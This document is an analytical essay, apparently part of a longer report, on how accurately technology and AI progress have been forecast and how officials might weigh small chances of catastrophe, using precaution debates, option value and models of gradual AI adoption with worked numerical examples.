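By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated how well AI would do on four tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

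| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so the Olympiad result alone does not prove the superforecasters wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' odds and about 2 in 1,000 by the specialists' odds. But the same advances in language models helped produce all four, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake instead of four.

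Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

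Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not beat the trend formula. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which such formulas predict well. Short-term accuracy was not clearly related to people's views of long-term danger, so the results cannot show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

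AI has continued to advance quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The tournament had no question about this index, so these results don't show which group forecast better, but a plan made in October 2025 that assumed little change would have been out of date 13 months later.

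Forecasters were also divided about mathematics. A 2025 survey asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

### Forecasts of AI that were too fast

Older forecasts often predicted advances too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions. Forecasters tended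 to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

Forecasters have also pushed back some recent predictions. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. In late 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his expected date for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030.

The forecasts that predicted progress too late were mostly about particular tests, while many that predicted it too early were about machines that could do everything a person does. An exam has a fixed set of questions, and developers can work towards it. "Any work a person can do" includes jobs that need hands, local knowledge or a client's trust, so a forecast that machines will do all of it fails if even one kind of work proves difficult.

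### Current estimates and how to use them

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the research organisation RAND in April 2026. Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Estimates of its arrival vary widely:

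- Some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years.
- Updated models based on computing power gave a central date of about 2030.
- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of about 2033, for a less demanding definition. In 2020 they had said about 2070.
- AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. A year earlier the median was 2060.

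Wording accounts for some of the spread. When the same 2023 survey asked about the "full automation of labor", the median was 2116 instead of 2047. The rest comes from disagreement among experts. Some believe larger versions of today's models will be enough for AGI, while others think it needs new methods. They also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development and how soon employers will be able to use the results.

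Sarma and colleagues consider the general move towards earlier dates a robust signal, but rate the robustness of individual dates and forecasts of economic impact as low. They point out that surveys, markets and models all moved in the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters read the same news and, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, often share social networks and incentives.

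They advise preparing for several plausible futures instead of planning around one date. A government should invest in measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical staff, independent testing of AI models and better tracking of progress. It should base safety measures on what models can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. It can adjust employment policy as the effects on jobs appear, provided it has already built the retraining and benefit systems it would need.

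This is good advice for measures that require little sacrifice, but less helpful for those that require a lot. Delaying the release of a valuable model, for example, may be worthwhile only if the danger is close, so an official still has to estimate when the danger will arrive. Sarma and colleagues also accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready on the shortest timelines.

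### Why social effects are harder to forecast

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked American predictions from that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. The low hit rate Mullins found for economic forecasts is consistent with this, although many of those forecasts had little to do with new technology.

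The effect depends on more steps. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workplaces, and measurable change in society. The chance of the social effect by a given date is therefore

P(effect) = P(capability) × P(deployment, given capability) × P(effect, given deployment).

For example, multiplying hypothetical chances of 80%, 60% and 50% gives 24%. A forecaster could correctly predict the capability but be wrong about the social change they expected to follow.

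Delays and preferences make the later steps uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to become markedly more productive after they began to adopt electricity. Kahn and Wiener's automated grocery stores were technically feasible, as Kay notes, but people did not want them. Even users can misjudge how a technology affects them. In a trial with early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Today's tools are far more capable, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to measure effects instead of relying on users' impressions.

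Benefits usually require all three steps, because a medicine or a household robot does little good until many people use it. Some harms require fewer, because a small group could misuse a dangerous capability before the public has access to it, although it would still face practical obstacles. Slow adoption may therefore justify discounting a technology's expected benefits more than its risk of misuse.

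An official also cannot correct for past errors by moving every probability in the same direction, because forecasts have erred in both directions. Fewer than half of the developments that Kahn and Wiener considered nearly certain came true, while the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years. It is more useful to calculate how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision.

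If the invented care robot matures, 10 million would be in use, each bringing a benefit of $1,000 a year and causing $400 of harm. A research programme costing $100 million a year pays for itself if the robot's chance of maturing is above 1.7%, so an estimate of 10% could be almost six times too high and the programme would still be worthwhile. But if each robot brought a benefit of only $500, the break-even chance would rise to 10%, leaving no margin for error in the forecast of the technology. The official should therefore put at least as much effort into finding out what the robot would do for people as into predicting when it will work.

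## How should a small chance of a very large impact be weighed?

The forecast for the care robot could be quite wrong without changing the decision. Decisions are harder when the worst outcome is unlikely but enormous. Suppose an official must allow or restrict a new technology without knowing whether it is benign or harmful. The invented payoffs below include missed benefits as well as harms.

| Option | If benign | If harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
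|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −3,000 | −3,000 | 2,800 |
| Restrict | +60 | −200 | −200 | 40 |

Restriction costs 40 if the technology is benign and saves 2,800 if it is harmful. With *p* as the chance of harm, the expected values are

- Proceed: 100 − 3,100p
- Restrict: 60 − 260p

Proceeding and restricting are worth the same when p = 40/2,840, or about 1.4%. At 1%, proceeding is worth 69 and restricting 57.4. At 2%, proceeding is worth 38 and restricting 54.8.

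Two other decision rules ignore *p*. Under maximin, the official picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, the official works out the most that each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which that shortfall is smallest. Under either rule, the official chooses restriction here, even if the chance of harm is one in a billion.

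The two rules can also disagree, because only minimax regret takes forgone benefits into account. If the benign technology were worth 3,000 instead of 100, restricting it could cause a regret of 2,940, more than the 2,800 that proceeding could cause. An official following minimax regret would then proceed, while one following maximin would still restrict.

With the original payoffs, an official who uses expected value needs to know whether the chance of harm is nearer 1% or 2%, and no forecast can settle that. For example, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament lie on either side of 1.4%.

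An official who is unsure of the chance can still get some guidance from expected values, because they depend only on the average chance. If 0.5% and 5% seem equally plausible, the official should use 2.75%, and therefore restrict. Wrongly proceeding can also be much worse than wrongly restricting. Proceeding when the true chance is 5% loses 102 in expected value, whereas restricting when it is 1% loses 11.6.

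### Weak and strong precaution

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. It covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. An official who accepts it cannot treat a lack of proof of harm as sufficient reason to leave a technology unrestricted, but must still decide whether a restriction is worth its cost.

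In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in the United States. They wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

The main argument for precaution comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, adds that firms must research the risks of a product if they have to show it is safe. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers when they hold most of the evidence.

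How much a developer can prove depends on the kind of harm. If each use carried a separate risk, a little over 200 harmless uses would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm per use was below 1.4%. Developers cannot run such a test on a self-copying organism, because they have only one world to release it into. Requiring this kind of proof for such a technology therefore amounts to banning it.

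The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. A ban on a genetically modified crop may prevent an unknown harm but also deprive poor people of cheap food. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, and dwell on vivid disasters without asking how likely they are.

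Defenders reply that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In the table, someone who opposed every possible harm would reject both options, since even restriction can end at −200, while someone who opposed only catastrophes would reject just one. This answers the charge of paralysis, but it again requires judging how large each harm is.

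The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the opposite complaint, that the weak version is trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. But opponents of regulation have often argued for doing nothing because firm proof was lacking.

### Hans Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. He called this a "heuristic of fear" in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that modern technology could threaten humanity's existence, and that nobody has the right to gamble with that for an improvement, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

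Jonas also defended forecasters whose warnings do not come true. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). He thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists afterwards if things turned out less badly than they had warned.

Giving extra weight to the more pessimistic forecast can change a decision. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and another at 2%. The plain average is 1.25%, low enough that an official using expected value allows the technology. If the pessimist's forecast counts three times as much, the average is 1.6%, high enough that the official restricts it.

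Critics say that systematically discounting favourable evidence distorts one's picture of the world and may do more harm than good. One reply is that scientists seek the truth whereas regulators seek to reduce harm, so they may reasonably use different standards of evidence. However, the −3,000 in the table already reflects how bad the disaster would be, so an official who also inflates its probability counts the severity twice. It would be clearer to keep the best estimate of the probability and state how much extra weight the disaster deserves.

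### A narrower rule for catastrophe

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) accepts precaution against the worst outcomes for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and in some cases nobody can assign a probability to the disaster. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) gives a separate rule for harm that cannot be undone, which treats early protection as an expense that keeps a choice open.

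Economists call the lack of any usable probability "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sees no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. Some economists object that people's choices always imply a probability. Sunstein answers that making choices does not prove knowledge of the odds, and gives the example of his two Labradors, which make choices about cars and strangers.

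The philosopher John Rawls named three conditions under which maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, can be reasonable: nobody can estimate the odds reliably, the decision maker cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

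Sunstein thinks Rawls's second condition rarely holds in real policy. Eliminating the worst scenarios for AI, for example, would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. He would therefore use maximin mainly when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it sacrifices little. In his example, a technology might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Following maximin strictly would mean banning it, which makes little sense if society can easily bear the loss.

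By this test, the official in the table has a fair case for restriction. Restriction gives up 40 to avoid a possible loss 15 times as large as the worst result under restriction. The case would be much weaker if the benign technology were worth 3,000.

Strict maximin is also hard to apply to a whole list of technologies, even if it seems sensible for each one, because budgets are limited. A government that spends whatever it takes to eliminate one conceivable catastrophe may have nothing left to prevent the next, or to prevent a very bad but less severe event with a 90% chance of happening.

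Officials often know something about the odds. If they know only that the chance of harm is between 2% and 30%, restriction has the higher expected value across the whole range. If the range is 1% to 5%, it includes the break-even point, so they still have to use judgement. Sunstein concludes that when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, strong protection against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability is reasonable, even if some precautions later prove unnecessary.

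### The proactionary principle

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the philosopher Max More, who advocates using technology to overcome human limits, proposed a rival to the precautionary principle. He asks decision makers to weigh the drawbacks of restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct effects, and to choose measures in proportion to the size and probability of the impact. He also asks them to treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones, so a disease that a new treatment could prevent matters as much as the treatment's side effects.

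These rules fit well with expected value, but two others do not. *Proactionary principle* (2013), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, reports that More places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. The triage rule in *The Proactionary Principle* puts known and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones.

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is a 1.4% chance of harm, and nobody could prove that the actual chance is above or below it. More's burden of proof would therefore let the technology proceed, because opponents would have to prove that the chance is higher, while the Wingspread burden would stop it, because proponents would have to prove that the chance is lower.

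More's best argument is that people learn about a technology by using it, and that a ban stops this learning. This is persuasive for a household robot, whose early faults would injure a few people and lead to a redesign, but much less so when the first serious error could be a pandemic. The triage rule has a similar weakness. It would prioritize a certain loss of 20 over a 1% chance of losing 3,000, even though the expected loss from that chance is larger, at 30.

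### Fat tails

The table has only one bad outcome, but a real technology could cause harms of many sizes. In work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the most extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. This happens when the distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases.

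Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000, and so on. Each possible loss adds 10 to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as more are included. If each larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would never exceed about 11.1.

Weitzman's reasoning, which he called the "dismal theorem", has three steps:

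1. Analysts have little data about extreme events, so they do not know how widely outcomes could vary. Allowing for this ignorance makes the tail fatter.
2. Each further loss hurts more as people become poorer. In the standard formula he used, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. When a fat tail meets unlimited harm, the expected loss can be infinite, and society should give up almost anything today to reduce the danger.

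An analyst can avoid the infinite result by capping the worst loss, for example at a value assigned to the end of civilisation. But the cap may determine the answer, and there is little evidence for any particular figure.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm must grow without limit as people approach zero consumption. Taken literally, those assumptions imply that society should spend nearly everything to remove a minute chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid, but no society does this. Governments can also learn and change course before the worst happens, which the simple version of the theorem leaves out.

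Nordhaus is right that the infinity depends on the assumptions, but the largest loss included in the calculation still affects the result. If the loss from proceeding in the table were 30,000 instead of 3,000, the break-even chance would fall from 1.4% to 0.13%. An analyst should therefore publish the largest loss used and show how changing it alters the result.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can judge long-run effects. James Lenman argued in 2000 that even small acts change who meets whom and which children are born, with consequences that continue for centuries, so the effects we can foresee may be a tiny share of the total. On this view, even the signs in the payoff table could be wrong, because an apparently benign technology might lead to disaster in 300 years.

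The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Hilary Greaves accepted this in 2016 for everyday acts, such as helping someone across a road, but not for cases where there are systematic reasons to expect both good and bad effects. For example, faster vaccine research saves lives and raises incomes, but may also spread skills that somebody could use to make a weapon. We have no reason to think these effects cancel out, and no agreed way to compare them.

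Many people who care about the distant future treat preventing extinction as an exception to cluelessness about long-term effects, because extinction would remove every later possibility. But preventing it is a clear gain only if the future would be good on balance. A more modest response is to give less weight to periods for which we lack evidence. Restricting a technology also has effects over centuries that we can't predict, so cluelessness gives no general reason to prefer inaction.

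### "If" and "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) questioned whether some imagined futures belong in the calculation at all. He complained that ethicists writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement would start by supposing that a technology might become possible and end by demanding action as though it were on its way, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present". This in effect raises *p* in the table to 1 without saying so.

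One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann objects when this becomes an accusation against anyone who doubts the research today. He also quotes workshop minutes on links between brains and computers. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and the minutes include a projection from these figures that patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

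That projection was too early, but not by much. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.

Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource. He thought speculation about mind-reading machines was distracting people from deep-brain stimulation, which already affected patients' moods, and from new materials and computerised surroundings. His example of a better approach was climate change, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it.

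Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientific progress without guidance and abandon some of their most important work. She thought the amount of speculation was beside the point. She argued that people should concentrate on whatever would bring about the most value, which may not be a current problem or the most likely one. Even an improbable outcome can justify preparation if the possible harm is great enough.

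Later events support Roache's view of what to study. Nordmann criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 claim that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI relied on a big assumption. Many forecasters now expect such AI well before 2050. An ethicist who had dismissed the subject as incredible would have lost nearly two decades of preparation. But Nordmann's point about language still holds, and an analyst can address it by always stating the probability along with the consequence.

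Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Nordmann's claim about scarce attention is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) presents three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, reported its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

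Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. All groups were much more concerned about the present problems than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that worrying about one makes readers worry less about the other.

However, Nordmann was mainly concerned with which subjects take up ethicists' time and public debate, and the experiments did not measure that. Legislatures can hold only a limited number of hearings and research councils have limited budgets, so one subject could still displace another in either place. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have different effects.

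Warnings of extinction may also have less influence than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning organisations, argue that such messages have not produced sustained public action on AI. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. An official who wants support for measures against a rare catastrophe may therefore gain more by choosing ones that also reduce ordinary harms.

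### A real case: faster science and engineered viruses

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024) quantifies a real decision of this kind, whether Open Philanthropy, where he was a research fellow, should pay to make science faster. Faster science brings forward better medicines and higher incomes, but it may also bring forward what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

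He compared total human welfare in two futures, one in which science continues and one in which it stops for a year. The main inputs for a simple version are:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Rise in future incomes from one year of science | 0.25% |
| Resulting gain in a person's lifetime welfare | 0.125% |
| Rise in life expectancy from one year of science | about ten weeks |
| Resulting gain in a person's lifetime welfare | 0.261% |

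The life-expectancy figure assumes that science accounts for 56% of the worldwide increase in recent decades. Clancy then imagines a parent who could delay the time of perils by one year. During that year the child would face an added chance *d* of dying, and if the child died the grandchild would never be born. One year of science therefore costs the family 2d lifetimes. Because discoveries take a long time to have an effect, only the grandchild benefits, by 0.125% + 0.261%. The break-even risk is

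d* = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.2% a year.

Clancy's preferred, more detailed model puts the break-even level at 0.12% a year, or roughly 10 million extra deaths in an average year with today's population. He estimated the actual danger from the 2022 tournament's forecasts. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an added risk of 0.002% a year, and the specialists' imply 0.04%, which is still only a third of the break-even level. Faster science is worth its risks on either set of forecasts, as long as civilisation survives.

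The possibility of extinction makes the result much less certain. Clancy's estimate of the annual extinction risk is 140 times higher with the specialists' forecasts than with the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the specialists' figure implies that nobody should speed up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current human welfare. By simple proportion, the superforecasters' figure would raise that limit to at least 14,000 years. A funder who valued the future at 1,000 years of current welfare would stop speeding up science under the specialists' forecasts but continue under the superforecasters'.

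Choosing how far ahead to look is also difficult. If extinction is ruled out, a longer view favours science, because more generations enjoy the gains. For example, the break-even risk in the simple version rises to about 0.26% if the parent also counts great-grandchildren. The possibility of extinction reverses this effect, because a longer view then means there is more to lose.

Clancy deals with part of the cluelessness problem by assuming a constant yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help. His basic model leaves out effects after that point. If the chance were 2% a year, benefits and harms 35 years from now would count for about half as much as those today, and those a century away for about 13%. This is a practical way to account for ignorance, but it cannot be used for extinction, which would determine what happens after such a change. He therefore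 models extinction separately and leaves the value of the long-run future open.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates, and so towards faster science. The specialists' estimates do come from a small sample, with only 14 experts in biosecurity. But both groups made their forecasts in 2022 and underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Clancy expects AI to remove some of the barriers to making biological weapons, so both sets of forecasts may now be too low. The result for ordinary deaths would hold even if the specialists' figures were too low by a factor of three. The result for extinction has no such margin unless the funder first decides how much the long-run future is worth.

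## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Clancy's funder and the official in the payoff table each had to choose once, on the evidence they had. Officials can often wait and learn more before choosing, but society goes without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new evidence could change the decision and a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Option value

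In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to calculate option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher were writing about development that destroys a natural landscape. A government that preserves a valley this year can still flood it next year, but it cannot undo the flooding.

A hypothetical technology yields 10 in its first year of use. After that, it yields another 100 if it is safe (80% likely) or loses 300 if it is harmful (20% likely). Waiting a year forfeits only the first 10. The results depend on whether the official can withdraw the technology and on what would show it to be safe or harmful.

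| Can the official withdraw it? | What reveals the truth within a year? | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The passage of time | 30 | 80 |
| No | Nothing | 30 | 20 |
| Yes | The passage of time | 90 | 80 |
| Yes | Only use | 90 | 20 |

If nobody can withdraw the technology, deploying now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 30. An official who waits a year and learns whether the technology is safe will deploy it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the official learns nothing during the year, deploying later is worth 20, because the gamble is the same but the first year's 10 is lost. The option value is therefore 80 − 20 = 60, well above the 10 lost by waiting.

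If the official can withdraw the technology and a year of use reveals the truth, deploying now is worth 10 + 80 = 90. Waiting would then lose a year of benefits without any advantage in return.

Imperfect evidence can justify a delay. Suppose the technology is irreversible and a year of research has a chance λ of revealing that it is harmful, if it is. Waiting is then worth 20 + 60λ, which is more than the 30 from deploying now if λ is above one in six. But if the first year of use were worth 60 instead of 10, as it might be for a vaccine in an epidemic, waiting would only match deploying now, even if the research were certain to reveal any harm.

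### Spreading a technology gradually

An official can also choose how widely people use a technology while the evidence comes in. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of this choice with AI in mind. It works as follows:

1. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one. Both improve each year, but the new one improves faster.
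2. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody has yet discovered. The chance that such a "disaster" lies ahead is μ. If it does, it has a chance of about λ of arriving in any year.
3. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).
4. If the disaster arrives, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage each year, in proportion to the technology's quality. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but each has a chance η of being unable to.
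5. A planner who wants the best result for society switches a sector over once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster.

The planner therefore adopts the technology in every sector whose yearly damage, as a multiple of the technology's quality, would be below a threshold L:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − r) / (μλη) − r / (ρ − g_O)]

Here α measures how well the new technology suits the sectors, *r* is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The threshold rises as the feared disaster becomes less likely and as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows.

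Acemoglu and Lensman chose illustrative numbers. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows 2% a year, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, twice the median risk of an existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuses. They report that adoption takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology grows 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows 3.8%.

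In year 30 of the slower-growth case, for example, μ has fallen to 5.3% and the old technology is 83.5% as good as the new one. The threshold is

L = 1 + 0.014 × [0.165 / (0.053 × 0.05 × 0.5) − 0.835 / 0.02] ≈ 2.2.

By then, the 29% of sectors with damage between 1 and 2.2 times their output have adopted the technology. The same formula gives the other dates.

| Year | Chance that a disaster lies ahead | Sectors using the technology, slower growth | Sectors using the technology, faster growth |
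|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With slower growth, adoption starts just after year 18 and ends in about year 43. With faster growth, the new technology pulls ahead sooner, so adoption starts in about year 9. But from about year 22 adoption falls behind the slower-growth case, and it ends in about year 59.

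### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Society should be slower to adopt a better technology when a sector that adopts it cannot switch back, because any damage then lasts for ever and grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a loss that grows 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its current yearly size. If it grows 3.8% a year, the multiple is 500. The technology's benefits grow in the same way, but a short delay gives up only a few years of them.

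The result depends on growth being close to the discount rate. With a 6% discount rate and everything else unchanged, adoption under the formula finishes in about year 24 with faster growth and year 31 with slower growth, so the paradox disappears. The long initial wait also depends on assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started 20% better, adoption in the slower-growth case would begin in about year 3 instead of year 18.

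The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), keeps the threshold formula but states the conclusions more cautiously. Its abstract limits the growth paradox to cases where the damage is large, and says adoption "typically" rather than always accelerates over time. Acemoglu and Lensman also reversed one condition, so that adoption accelerates if the new technology's growth advantage is below a certain level, rather than above it as in the working paper. They added a warning that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

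The model is therefore better evidence for gradual adoption than for any particular number of years. Generative AI has spread much faster than either path, judging by its number of users, although a count of users is not the same as a share of sectors.

### When firms choose the date

In this model, firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. In the slower-growth case, if a disaster would cost society four times a sector's output and the firms would pay half of that, they adopt in about year 29, but the best date for society is about year 40. A tax on using the technology could make them wait. It would need to be about 20% of the sector's output in year 29 and could fall to about 12% by year 40 as a disaster became less likely.

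A government would need to know the damage in each sector to set such sector-specific taxes. A single tax rate for all sectors could slow adoption but not change which sectors adopt the technology first. This matters if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies, which might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy.

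They suggest a regulatory sandbox for such cases, in which sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind is always better than leaving the decision to firms when firms bear less than the full damage. The government still has to work out which sectors belong in the sandbox, but that takes less information than setting a separate tax for each sector.

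### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. They justify this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and shows that their conclusion can change if people discover harms only by using the technology.

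In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the scale of use in the first period. Someone who deploys at half scale has a 50% chance of finding out that the technology is harmful. Applied to the invented technology, with no way of withdrawing it, deployment at a fraction *x* of full scale is worth

10x + 80 − 60 × [x² + (1 − x)].

The bracket covers the case where the technology is harmful. The official discovers the harm with probability *x* and is left with a fraction *x* of the damage. The official misses it with probability 1 − *x*, expands to full scale and suffers all the damage. The best choice is to start at about 58% of full scale, which is worth about 40. Full deployment is worth 30, and waiting is worth 20 because nobody learns anything.

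Now suppose the chance of harm is 30% instead of 20%. Full deployment is worth −10, so an official who could not learn would refuse it. Starting at 56% of full scale is worth about 8, because the official might discover that the technology is harmful before expanding. The prospect of learning makes an optimistic official more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. Gans's general results for the first period are:

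| How evidence arises | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Laboratory evidence suits products such as medicines and building materials, which behave in much the same way after release. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools. It might discourage students by making assessment harder, but over a longer period it might also give them personal tuition. A short test could detect the first effect and miss the second, delaying a useful technology.

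He also finds that preparing for harm can reduce the need to learn about it. If a technology's use is reversible and reveals the harm, a government that has already invested in cyber-security or retraining gains less from adopting the technology quickly to gather evidence.

The weakness of Gans's argument is the model's assumption that full-scale use reveals any harm by the end of the first period. Some harms, such as those from asbestos, take decades to appear, and rapid adoption would then expose more people without producing evidence any sooner. The argument fits a software fault that users notice within days much better than a disease that develops long after exposure.

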